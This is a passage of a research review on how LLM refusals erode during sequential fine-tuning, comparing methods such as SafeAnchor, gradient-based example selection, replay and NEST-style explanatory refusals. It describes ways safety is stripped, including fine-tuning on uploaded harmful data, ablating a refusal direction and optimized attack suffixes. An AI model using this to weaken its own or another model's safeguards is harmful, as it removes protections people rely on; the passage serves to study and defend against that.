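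They also removed each model's own direction to see how many refusals depended on it. This eliminated 69% of the starting Llama 3's refusals of toxic prompts, but only 6% for the Llama 3 trained on supplied answers. The result was similar when they repeated the training with different random seeds. The trained model had refused every toxic prompt in the test, mostly by some means other than the extracted direction. It may use another direction or another layer, but they can't say which because they looked at only one layer per model.

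*RefusalGuard* (2026) appears to contradict this, but both results can be right. It reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, the math test, made two models substantially less safe, and that a method designed to preserve the internal structure behind refusals kept them much safer. Preserving that structure may well preserve the behavior that came with it, as matching the starting model's scores did here. But a model can also learn to refuse in a new way that doesn't rely on the old structure.

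### How far the results carry

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that they studied two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and sequences of only three tasks, so longer sequences, larger models and reasoning models remain untested. In a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B, the two replay signals differed in the same way, but training without replay did much less damage, raising attack success from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

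The harmful requests were fixed, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who rewrites a request until it works. Automated judges scored every reply, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The disagreement over Mistral's toxic prompts suggests that a manual check would be worthwhile. The LoRA rank and the number of stored examples never varied, all the safety examples came from one source, and most of the experiments used a single random seed.

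The main contrasts are too large for these problems to explain. When training without replay used the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs, the results were nearly the same as those of ordinary training. Repeating one task order with three seeds changed attack success by only a few points. Attack success also rose on three other sets of harmful requests, though by widely varying amounts. For Llama 3, the rise ranged from about 12 points on AdvBench, another public collection, to nearly 28 on HarmBench.

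### Why TRACE found so little change

Wang and colleagues concluded that training on general tasks leaves safety largely unaffected. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used three of the same eight tasks and found large safety losses in every task order, but the two studies differed in almost every other way.

| | TRACE | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama 2 chat, 7B and 13B | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
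| Tasks | All eight, ending with German news | Three, in six orders |
| Training | Full, LoRA and replay | LoRA, with and without replay |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 at its peak |
| Batch size | 128 | 16 |
| Harmful requests | 178, all seeking hate speech | 240 of several kinds |
| Scoring | GPT-4 picks the less harmful of two answers, or a tie | A classifier marks each answer harmful or not |
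| Harmless requests | None | 750 |

The difference in scoring alone could explain much of the disagreement. Llama 3's attack success rate rose by 27.7 points, but up to 72% of its answers could still have been ties in a comparison like TRACE's.

The training was probably harsher as well. TRACE's LoRA runs made about 1,600 weight updates over eight tasks, while these runs made about 2,800 over three. These runs also used smaller batches and a higher learning rate, which Qi and colleagues found generally more harmful to safety. TRACE's 7B model had also broken down by the end of its LoRA run and may have been unable to write a convincing harmful answer, whereas the Mistral and Llama 3 models kept nearly all of what they had learned from the three tasks.

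The starting model also affects how much safety is lost. *DataRx* (2026) found that Mistral, the least safe of its starting models, became substantially less safe even at a learning rate of 0.00002. The paper suggests that some earlier research underestimated the risk by using safer models and cautious learning rates. TRACE's full fine-tuning of Llama 2 also combined a safer model with a cautious learning rate. But weak initial safety doesn't fully explain the losses, because Llama 3 started with an attack success rate of only 5.8% and lost more safety than Mistral did.

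TRACE's finding may still hold for the models and training that Wang and colleagues used, but the newer results show that it can't be a general rule about these tasks. To find out which difference matters most, someone would need to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same three tasks with each of the two recipes, then score each of its replies to the HarmBench requests and TRACE's 178 prompts separately.

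## Safety across sequences of professional domains

A company might adapt a chat model to medicine, then law, then programming. Two 2026 studies tracked safety across such sequences. In both, the researchers had developed a method for protecting safety, and they ran the competing methods themselves.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical exam questions, then legal reasoning, then programming. In an appendix, they extended the sequence with finance and general science. They used LoRA and made three passes over 5,000 training examples for each domain.

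### A safety score made of three tests

Guo and colleagues combine three results, each out of 100, into one safety score:

$$\text{Safety} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{HarmBench} + \text{TruthfulQA} + (100 - \text{BBQ bias})\big)$$

The HarmBench part of the combined score is the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ tests its answers for social bias. The table shows the combined score after each domain.

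| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 | 13.3 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 | 8.1 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 7.4 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 2.0 |

SafeGrad, an earlier method, removes the part of each weight update that conflicts with safety. It did best of the seven alternatives but still lost 37 points over five domains.

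These safety differences do not show up in the scores on professional work. After three domains, the average on the medical, legal and programming tests was 62.7 with ordinary LoRA and 61.4 with SafeAnchor, up from 38.2 at the start. After five, the domain averages were 57.8 with LoRA and 58.9 with SafeAnchor, while the safety scores were almost 57 points apart. Exam questions and programming tasks never call for a refusal, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still score as well on both.

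### A fall too large for refusals alone

Refusals make up a third of the score, so a model that stopped refusing altogether would lose at most 33.3 points and still score at least 58.1 if the other two parts, truthfulness and bias, held steady. With ordinary LoRA, the score fell to 43.6 after three domains and 24.9 after five. After the fifth domain, truthfulness and bias must have lost at least 99 points between them, out of a possible 200.

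That is hard to believe, because a model that guesses at random shows little bias under most ways of scoring BBQ. Even a badly damaged model should therefore keep much of that part of the score. Guo and colleagues don't report the score's three parts separately, so readers can't check.

Some of the combined scores may actually be refusal rates. SafeAnchor checks that the model's refusal rate stays above 95% of its starting value, but the paper calculates this threshold as 0.95 × 91.4, where 91.4 is the combined score. The paper also attributes the flattening of the LoRA curve to a refusal rate approaching a floor of about 20%. That explanation would make sense if 24.9 were a refusal rate, but it is odd for an average of three tests.

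The other starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, raises a similar doubt. To get its starting score of 88.7, the model must have refused at least 66% of the harmful requests, even if its results on truthfulness and bias were perfect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that their version of Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 52% of HarmBench requests harmfully before any further training. The gap is large, although the two groups used different judges and selections of prompts, and may have used different versions of the model.

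The evidence for SafeAnchor goes beyond the combined score. Guo and colleagues also tested the models after three domains with a shortened automated attack, which adds a string of optimized text to each harmful request. SafeAnchor's model refused 78.4% of the requests, compared with 31.2% for ordinary LoRA. On a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, SafeAnchor scored 81.3 and ordinary LoRA scored 38.7. SafeAnchor probably protects refusals in this experiment, though the exact size of the benefit is unclear.

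### Why the LoRA curve flattens

With ordinary LoRA, the safety score fell by 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points over the five domains in turn. The smaller losses at the end don't mean that training had become safer, because a score has less room to fall as it approaches the lowest value it can realistically reach (a floor effect). As a share of the score remaining before each domain, the losses were 14%, 21%, 29%, 25% and 24%, so the slowdown nearly disappears.

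A floor can't fully explain this, though, because the losses also shrank in the last two steps for SafeGrad and for the run with safety examples mixed in, and both still scored above 50. Finance and science may do less damage than code. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of the first three domains, which made little difference, but they always put finance and science last.

### How SafeAnchor protects refusals

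SafeAnchor uses 500 stored examples, some of them refusals of harmful requests and others helpful answers to harmless ones. For each LoRA layer, it estimates which changes to the weights would most affect the probability of those answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect, out of more than 100,000 possible directions. During training on a new domain, SafeAnchor removes the part of each update that lies along the protected directions:

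$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g$$

Here g is the update for the new domain, and V contains the protected directions. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak et al.) uses a similar idea, but it protects the strongest directions in the model's weights regardless of what they do, while SafeAnchor looks for the ones tied to safety.

Three additions refine this:

- SafeAnchor relaxes the restriction in layers that matter less to safety, because the strict version cost 4.4 points on the domain tests.
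- A penalty discourages changes in the model's output on the stored examples.
- After each domain, the model answers 200 HarmBench requests. If its refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the starting value, it trains for another 200 steps with the safety examples mixed in.

Most of SafeAnchor's safety gain comes from the restriction on updates, which raised the safety score after three domains from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty added 1.3 points and the repair step 1.5. The repair step and the final test each use 200 requests from HarmBench, and the paper doesn't say whether the two sets overlap. Any overlap would favor SafeAnchor, but probably not by much, because the repair step has such a small effect.

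### Leaving out the examples with large gradients

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, published by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues in July 2026, takes a different approach by changing only which examples the model trains on. The method needs no safety examples and does not protect any part of the model.

The sequence begins with Dolly, a set of 15,000 everyday instructions with answers, and continues with math problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2). Bach and colleagues put Dolly first to reduce excessive refusals, so they intended some loss of refusals. They trained three models with LoRA, making one pass over each task.

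For each training example, they calculate the gradient, which shows how the model's weights would have to change to make the given answer more likely. The size of that gradient is

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta) \rVert_2$$

where L is the model's error on example i. In every batch, they drop examples with unusually high or low error, then train on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

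The paper measures safety mainly with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and uses the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. It also counts truthfulness and four tests of common sense and reading as measures of alignment. Scores on those four tests typically differed by only a point or two between methods, so they add little information about safety.

The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the four stages of training, with backward transfer on the tasks in brackets.

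| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 44.2 (+0.2) | 36.7 (−1.7) | 16.6 (−18.5) |
| Random selection | 31.9 (+0.8) | 31.1 (+0.4) | 11.8 (−19.8) |
| O-LoRA | 23.3 (+6.4) | 16.5 (−8.8) | 6.8 (−12.4) |
| Medium-sized gradients | 18.3 (−1.7) | 10.2 (−1.8) | 6.0 (−4.3) |

Random selection is the fair baseline for the method, because training on fewer examples does less harm by itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, random selection accounts for almost half of the improvement from 44.2% to 18.3%. Selecting examples by gradient helped all three models more than random selection did.

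Task forgetting and safety loss followed quite different patterns. With all the examples, Llama-3.1-8B forgot nothing on average but had the highest attack success rate, while Qwen3-4B forgot the most and had the lowest. Using backward transfer to rank these two models by safety would have put them in the wrong order.

Training Qwen3-4B on selected examples instead of all of them improved its backward transfer from −18.5% to −4.3%, and almost all of the improvement comes from GSM8K. With all the examples, its math score fell from 76.6 just after GSM8K training to 40.4 at the end, compared with a fall from 69.9 to 61.8 with selected examples. The model trained on selected examples learned less math and so had less to forget, but it still finished 21 points ahead in math. It finished about 4 points behind on medical questions.

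### What large gradients have in common

Among 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 55 in the middle group, and 202 in the group with the smallest gradients. Chat models tend to write long replies, so training them to give a one-word answer requires a large change. The method therefore removes many short answers, which are common in benchmarks like TRACE.

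Bach and colleagues suggest that examples with large gradients pull a model back towards its behavior before instruction and safety training. In a single round of training on Dolly, models trained on these examples ended up closer to the pretrained model than the others did. But answer length could be a simpler explanation for much of the result. Models trained on small-gradient examples, which have the longest answers, were even safer than those trained on medium-gradient examples, though they scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the tasks. Comparing the method with filtering by answer length would show whether calculating gradients is worth the 50% increase in training time.

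Limiting the size of the updates did not work as well as leaving the examples out. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best setting for limiting updates reduced attack success only from 36.7% to 31.2%.

Related experiments select examples by the direction of their gradients instead of their size, which seems to reduce the harm to safety without removing it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) started with about 939,000 instructions and removed the 20% whose gradients were closest in direction to those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest cut the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety did less damage than training on 100 random ones, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

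### What an average over checkpoints hides

Bach and colleagues report the attack success rate only as an average over all four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each task. This average doesn't show whether the model became more or less safe over the sequence. For example, rates of 20%, 30%, 55% and 72% would average about 44% in this order or in reverse, but the final model's rate would be 72% in the first case and 20% in the second.

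If safety declines steadily, the average across checkpoints overstates the final model's safety. SafeAnchor's LoRA run would average 48.2 over its five checkpoints, nearly double its final score of 24.9. SafeAnchor itself would average 85.4, compared with a final score of 81.6, so the gap between the two would shrink from 57 points to 37.

With selected examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered an average of 18.3% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mostly to differences between stages. Since no rate can fall below zero, a spread this wide means that the model answered more than 30% of the harmful requests at some point in training, even though the method's average looks safe compared with the alternatives.

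The paper's figures for two other task orders, such as 7.8% and 15.5% with random selection, are probably also averages across checkpoints, because the paper reports averages unless otherwise noted. The finished models' rates may therefore be different.

An average reflects a temporary rise in harmful answers that a single test at the end could miss. Publishing all four rates would have shown both that rise and the overall trend. Bach and colleagues do publish the individual task scores, so readers can trace Qwen3-4B's forgetting to GSM8K.

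### Comparing the losses per step

*SafeAnchor* provides a loss per step directly. For the other study, it takes an assumption. If attack success started at a and rose by the same amount s after each of four tasks, the average over the checkpoints would be

$$\frac{(a+s)+(a+2s)+(a+3s)+(a+4s)}{4} = a + 2.5s$$

Llama-3.1-8B started at 3.2% and averaged 44.2% with all the examples, so s would be about 16 points. With selected examples, s would be about 6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 2.1%, s would be about 14 points with all the examples and about 3 with selected examples.

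These figures are close to SafeAnchor's 13.3 points per domain with ordinary LoRA and 2.0 with protection, but the resemblance means little because one study counts harmful answers while the other combines refusals with truthfulness and bias. The starting models, tasks and learning rates also differ. The assumption of a steady rise is doubtful too, since for Llama-3.1-8B with selected examples it would lead to a final value of about 27%, below the 30% that the spread of the results implies.

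Both studies support the view that ordinary training on a series of harmless tasks can keep lowering safety well after the first task. How quickly safety falls depends on the model and the domain. *SafeTune* (2026) reports results for 16 combinations of model and type of training data, including medicine, law and code, all tested in the same way. Safety losses were common, but training on code made almost no difference for some models. In *SafeAnchor*, code lowered safety the most of the five domains.

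The two studies also tested some of the same competing methods, but their results disagree. In *SafeAnchor*, O-LoRA recovered only 5 of the 48 points that ordinary LoRA lost. In the gradient study, it cut the attack success rate by roughly half or more on all three models. O-LoRA isn't designed for safety, so the weak result is unsurprising, and the strong one may be specific to the gradient study's models and tasks.

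### When developers test their own methods

Researchers who propose a method know it well and have a reason to find settings that suit it, but they rarely know the competing methods as well. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that runs its own tests, adds that papers in this field usually use different models, data and scoring, which makes their results hard to compare.

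Guo and colleagues adapted each competing method to a sequence of domains, trained with five random seeds and released their code. They also show that a stricter setting of SafeAnchor scores slightly higher on safety than the one they used, so they did not just choose the setting with the highest safety score.

*SafeAnchor*'s weakest point is its comparison with the simplest alternative, mixing safety examples into the training data. With safety examples as 10% of the data, Mistral still ended 27 points below its starting score after three domains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used nearly the same proportion of safety examples, and the same LoRA rank, peak learning rate, batch size and number of passes. Their Mistral model ended with an attack success rate of 1.0%, but it also refused many more harmless requests, a side effect that neither Guo and colleagues nor Bach and colleagues measured.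 The choice of examples may explain the difference. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filtered theirs and made 70% of them refusals, while Guo and colleagues describe theirs only as safety data from BeaverTails, a public collection. A better mix might have reduced *SafeAnchor*'s lead considerably.

Safe LoRA, another of the competing methods, also did better in Guo and colleagues' tests than in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's. Guo and colleagues applied it after each domain and report that it raised Mistral's safety score by 18 points over ordinary LoRA. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it after all the training had finished and saw a large benefit for Mistral only at their strictest setting.

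Independent tests can sharply change how effective a method appears. *TamperBench* (2026) reimplemented RSN-Tune, which strengthens the parts of a model tied to safety before fine-tuning on harmless data. It found no evidence that the method helped, and the original code gave the same result.

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have retested either SafeAnchor or gradient-based selection. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado discuss SafeAnchor but didn't run it. A useful retest would compare SafeAnchor with replaying their 500 examples on the same sequence of domains, and report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately after each domain.

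## Benchmarks in which safety is learned first and then forgotten

The sequences described so far begin with a chat model that its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests. In another design, researchers start with a base model, which has had no instruction tuning or safety training, teach it safety as the first task, and then train it on something else. They score the loss of safety the same way they score forgetting on any other task.

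When safety is the first task, it has its own column in the score matrix, and R(1,1) records how safe the model was just after learning it. The researchers also have all the safety data, so they can replay or change it and see whether the model stays safe for longer. However, a few thousand examples stand in for the much longer safety training of a released model, so large losses in these experiments don't show that a commercial chat model would lose as much.

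### Two tasks in both orders

In an early experiment of this kind, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then a capability task, then repeated the experiment in the reverse order. One safety task was ToxiGen, where the model labels statements about minority groups as toxic or harmless. The other was BBQ, the test of social bias that is also part of SafeAnchor's score.

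The models forgot more when they learned safety first than when they learned the capability task first. That could mean safety is more fragile, but the tasks may also differ in how far their scores can fall. A model that scores 90% on a two-choice test can lose 40 points before it is just guessing, while one that scores 70% can lose only 20. Raw losses therefore tend to understate forgetting on the task the model learned less well.

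Ung and colleagues also asked whether the loss falls evenly on the groups that the safety data describes. In the notation of the score matrix, forgetting of the first task is

$$F = R(1,1) - R(2,1)$$

The same subtraction for the examples about one group, g, gives F_g. Biased forgetting compares the group that lost the most with the average:

$$B = \max_g F_g - F$$

When a model was trained on ToxiGen and then on CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy on ToxiGen fell by 38.05 points, from about 91% to 53%. Biased forgetting was 10.09, which means accuracy on the worst-affected group fell by about 10 points more than the average, or about 48 points. Someone who checked only the average after each update could miss that a model had become much worse at recognizing abuse of one group.

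The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because 53% is close to guessing when there are two labels. A model that has just learned to answer yes-or-no questions might give nearly every ToxiGen statement the same label, and its accuracy for each group would then depend on what share of that group's statements deserve that label. Groups with different mixes of toxic and harmless statements would show different losses even if the model had forgotten the same amount about all of them. Separate scores for toxic and harmless statements would show whether this happened.

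Training on 5% of the safety data reversed most of the loss, so the loss was probably in large part what Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. However, neither safety task requires the model to refuse anything, and a model that labels a hateful sentence correctly may still write one on request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, whose experiments count harmful answers directly, later extended the comparison of task orders from two tasks to three.

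### Six methods against one new task

Alssum and colleagues added refusals to this design in *Unforgotten Safety*. In their scenario, a company does the safety training and then fine-tunes the model on data a customer uploads. The safety task has 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. The customer's task is solving math problems (GSM8K), labeling film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), or programming in Python. They trained a separate model for each customer task, using LoRA with three passes over the data.

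They compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods from continual learning. Two of them, elastic weight consolidation and dark experience replay, are familiar from earlier experiments. The other four work as follows:

- *Learning without forgetting* stores no safety data. It penalizes changes in the model's final internal representation of the customer's own examples.
- *A-GEM*, a cheaper version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, uses stored safety examples to check and correct each update.
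- *Refresh Learning* replays stored examples, but makes a small step of deliberate unlearning before each update.
- *MagMax* works after training. For each weight, it compares the change made by safety training with the change made by the new task, and keeps the larger one.

A-GEM's check is simple enough to write out. If g is the update for the new task and s is the gradient of the error on the safety examples, A-GEM leaves g alone when the two agree. When their dot product is negative, it uses

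$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^{\top}s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

The methods that store examples kept enough safety examples to equal 5% of the customer's data, or 250 for math and film reviews and 500 for code. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, with the score on the new task in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Math | Film reviews | Code |
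|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |
| MagMax | 16.0 (22.8) | 2.2 (90.4) | 9.3 (14.6) |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 (22.0) | 0.2 (87.3) | 0.0 (20.1) |

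The three methods with stored safety examples nearly eliminated harmful answers, usually with a small drop in performance on the new task. Elastic weight consolidation left most of the damage from math training in place and cut the model's code score by more than half.

Training on film reviews reduced safety surprisingly little. One explanation is that learning to label sentences changes the model less than learning to solve problems does. Another is that a model used to replying "positive" or "negative" can't give a useful answer to a request for malware. Testing whether the model still gives useful answers to harmless requests would distinguish the two, but Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in a second set of experiments, where 10% of the customer's data was harmful requests with harmful answers.

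In those runs, ordinary fine-tuning produced attack success rates of 77% to 87%, while dark experience replay kept them between 1.7% and 5.9%. A-GEM's rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, as expected, because the harmful examples conflict directly with the stored refusals.

Preserving safety had a drawback here too, as models trained with dark experience replay refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Half of the original safety data was harmless, but the replay memory holds only harmful requests and refusals, so it contains no examples of requests the model should answer. Adding harmless examples to the memory would be an obvious next experiment.

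Learning without forgetting looks best on this measure, with over-refusal of 3% or less. But its reported attack success rates are identical to one decimal place with and without the harmful data on all three tasks. No other method shows anything similar, and with 20% harmful data, the attack success rate for learning without forgetting on math jumps to 55.6%. One of the tables may contain a copying error, so the method's apparent advantage is hard to trust until someone checks.

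Alssum and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, but only on math, and probably with the harmful data included, since that was their default. Dark experience replay lowered attack success from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma. Learning without forgetting lowered attack success to 12.5% on Mistral, but the math score dropped from 49.8 to 36.6.

### Why one step is a weak test

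Every run in that study has one safety task and one new task, which is enough to show that a method can preserve refusals through a single update. Continual learning is mostly about what happens over further updates, which the study doesn't test.

Small losses in safety compound over successive updates. For example, a hypothetical method that keeps 98% of a model's refusals at each update would keep about 82% after ten updates, while one that keeps 95% would keep about 60%. After one update, the two differ by only three percentage points, a difference that may not be detectable with a small set of test prompts.

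Longer sequences also complicate some methods. Learning without forgetting needs a reference model to imitate. With one new task, the safety-trained model is the natural choice. When a second new task arrives, a developer has to choose between that model, which was not trained on the first new task, and the latest model, whose refusals may already have weakened. A replay memory only has to store safety examples at first, but after ten new tasks it must either grow or divide its space among safety and those ten tasks. A benchmark with only one new task also cannot show whether task order matters, or whether refusals fade and return as they did in the longer sequences.

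The tables in *Unforgotten Safety* don't give the model's scores straight after safety training. These scores, R(1,1), are the baseline for any measure of forgetting. Without them, readers can compare the methods with each other but can't calculate how much safety the model lost under each one.

### Safety first in a sequence of four

*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, 2026) puts safety first in a longer sequence, followed by code, creative writing and math. The paper tests ProxyMix, a method that varies how much old data a model replays as training goes on.

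A small neural network, the controller, makes that decision. Every 50 training steps, it receives the model's current error on each task so far and whether that error is rising or falling, then sets the shares of new and old data. Shihab and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a model with 410 million parameters, using 200 runs through whole task sequences. They then froze it and used it to train Llama-3-8B. They estimate that training the controller directly on the large model would have taken about 50 times as much computation.

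This can work only if small and large models tend to forget the same things. Shihab and colleagues ranked tasks by how much each model forgot and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between small and large models. Agreement was weaker for medicine and law, where the small models performed poorly to begin with.

They describe their safety measure as a balanced score:

$$S = \text{RefusalAcc}_{\text{harmful}} - \gamma\,\text{OverRefusal}_{\text{benign}}$$

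The first term is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The second is the share of harmless requests it refuses, multiplied by a penalty, γ. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on the first term but loses 100γ. A model that replies "B" to everything scores zero, so the measure also detects that failure.

How well this discourages blanket refusal depends on γ, whose value Shihab and colleagues don't give. With ProxyMix, Llama refused 81.2% of harmful requests and 11.7% of harmless ones. If γ were 1, Llama would score 69.5 and a model that refuses everything would score 0. If γ were below about 0.21, the model that refuses everything would score higher than Llama.

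The reported score for this sequence is 85.3, but the formula subtracts a penalty from 81.2, so its result can't be higher than 81.2. A plain average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered is 84.8, which is close to the reported score, so the researchers may have used some other combination. They publish both rates, and it is safer to read them separately. The last column adds d′, which is calculated from those rates and measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

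| Replay method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% old data | 58.7 | 89.1 | 1.45 |
| Random, 30% old data | 67.3 | 86.4 | 1.55 |
| InsCL | 74.8 | 87.2 | 1.80 |
| ProxyMix | 81.2 | 88.3 | 2.08 |
| Controller trained on the large model | 82.5 | 88.1 | 2.11 |

InsCL is an earlier method that chooses old data by how similar its instructions are to the new ones. Increasing random replay from 10% to 30% mostly made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and barely changed d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes the two. Compared with 30% random replay, training with ProxyMix led the model to refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones.

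The controller replayed the most safety data just after the safety task, less during code, and more again during creative writing. Shihab and colleagues attribute the later increase to style changes during the writing task that disturbed the model's refusals. A fixed share of replay would have been too large at one stage or too small at another.

They also trained a controller without the safety part of its reward. Averaged over their five sequences, the safety score fell from 85.8 to 78.4, while forgetting of the trained tasks rose only from 8.6 to 9.3 points. So a controller that preserves old tasks in general doesn't automatically preserve refusals. However, only one of the five sequences teaches safety. In the other four, the safety score reflects the refusal behavior the model started with, so the comparison is only partly about forgetting a first task.

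### Refusals that last longer

Researchers who control the safety task can ask which kind of safety training survives best. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suspected that standard refusals are poor examples to train on. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its replies to ordinary instructions accounted for only about 1% of them.

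They propose that a stock refusal is separate from the rest of what the model has learned. It barely depends on the request, and the model would seldom have written it on its own. Training can quickly teach the model to give this reply to harmful requests, and later training can undo that just as quickly.

One experiment compared training a model on different replies to the same harmful prompts. The model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, and learned an arbitrary, unrelated sentence just as fast. Results were different for replies written for each request, which also required much smaller changes to the model. On the same four prompts, the gradient at the output layer had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, and 7.3 for the request-specific replies.

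Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues then trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They varied only the replies to the harmful instructions: fixed refusals, a chat model's usual answers, or answers from a chat model told to analyze why the request was harmful. They call the last kind NEST. Afterwards, they trained each model on 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer before and after the Alpaca training.

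| Safety replies | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| Chat model's usual answers | 46.5 → 63.8 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 37.7 → 68.7 |
| Explanations (NEST) | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

The models taught to explain ended up safest in all three cases, but they didn't always lose the least safety. On Qwen, they started out safer than the models taught fixed refusals and then lost more. Their harmful answers rose by 29.9 points, compared with 25.6 for fixed refusals, so explanations did worse by the usual measure of forgetting. The rise was smallest with the chat model's usual answers on both Qwen and Mistral.

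The results look different when measured by the share of originally safe answers that stayed safe. Qwen kept 50% of them with fixed refusals, 68% with a chat model's ordinary refusals and 58% with explanations. Mistral kept 18%, 33% and 33%, and Llama kept 35%, 50% and 61%. Fixed refusals are clearly the most fragile by this measure. The advantage of explanations over ordinary refusals is much less certain, and appears clearly only on Llama.

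A second test on Llama used math problems in place of Alpaca. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model taught fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one taught explanations. Here the model taught explanations ended with a higher refusal rate and had a smaller drop, though it still lost about half of its refusals.

Over-refusal doesn't explain the benefit. Before the later training, both versions of Llama refused between 9% and 10% of XSTest's safe prompts and about 76% of its unsafe ones. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues didn't repeat the test afterwards, so it isn't clear how these rates changed. Longer answers also don't always contain less harmful content. Under a strict threshold that counted only detailed, usable harmful content, 5.2% of replies from the model taught explanations were harmful, compared with 4.0% from the one taught fixed refusals.

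The effect was smaller with DPO. Using NEST to choose the better answer in each pair lowered the final rate of harmful answers by 2 to 4 points across three models. Wording helped, but safety was still far from durable. Mistral began with almost no harmful answers under either version and ended above 70% under both.

It is also unclear which property of the explanations helps. They are longer, more varied, more specific to the request and less surprising to the original model. In another DPO experiment, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues chose among answers that were all safe. The least surprising answers gave a final harmful rate of 58.6%, compared with 65.8% for the most surprising, even though the latter group had started out slightly safer. This suggests that surprise is one factor, but the two groups of answers could also have differed in length and variety.

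### Is this ordinary forgetting?

Benchmarks that treat safety as the first task assume that models lose it in the same way as any other skill. Alssum and colleagues state this explicitly, attributing the safety damage from fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. A stronger claim is that the two losses are a single phenomenon, in which a safety rule is forgotten by the same process as a fact about chemistry. If so, methods developed for one problem should work on the other.

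Methods designed to prevent forgetting in general also preserve safety to a large extent. A-GEM and dark experience replay were first used to protect image classifiers, and both preserved refusals. The transfer also works in training before release. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses one method to find a model whose reward stays high even after later updates change it somewhat, and tests it on safety followed by ordinary instructions and on math followed by code. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) includes two safety datasets alongside math in its tests of forgetting, on the grounds that fine-tuning often erodes safety.

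*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for directions in the weights that are specific to safety. The main directions of helpful and harmful updates overlapped strongly, which suggests that they are directions for learning in general. If so, methods that block updates along supposed safety directions would also block some useful learning.

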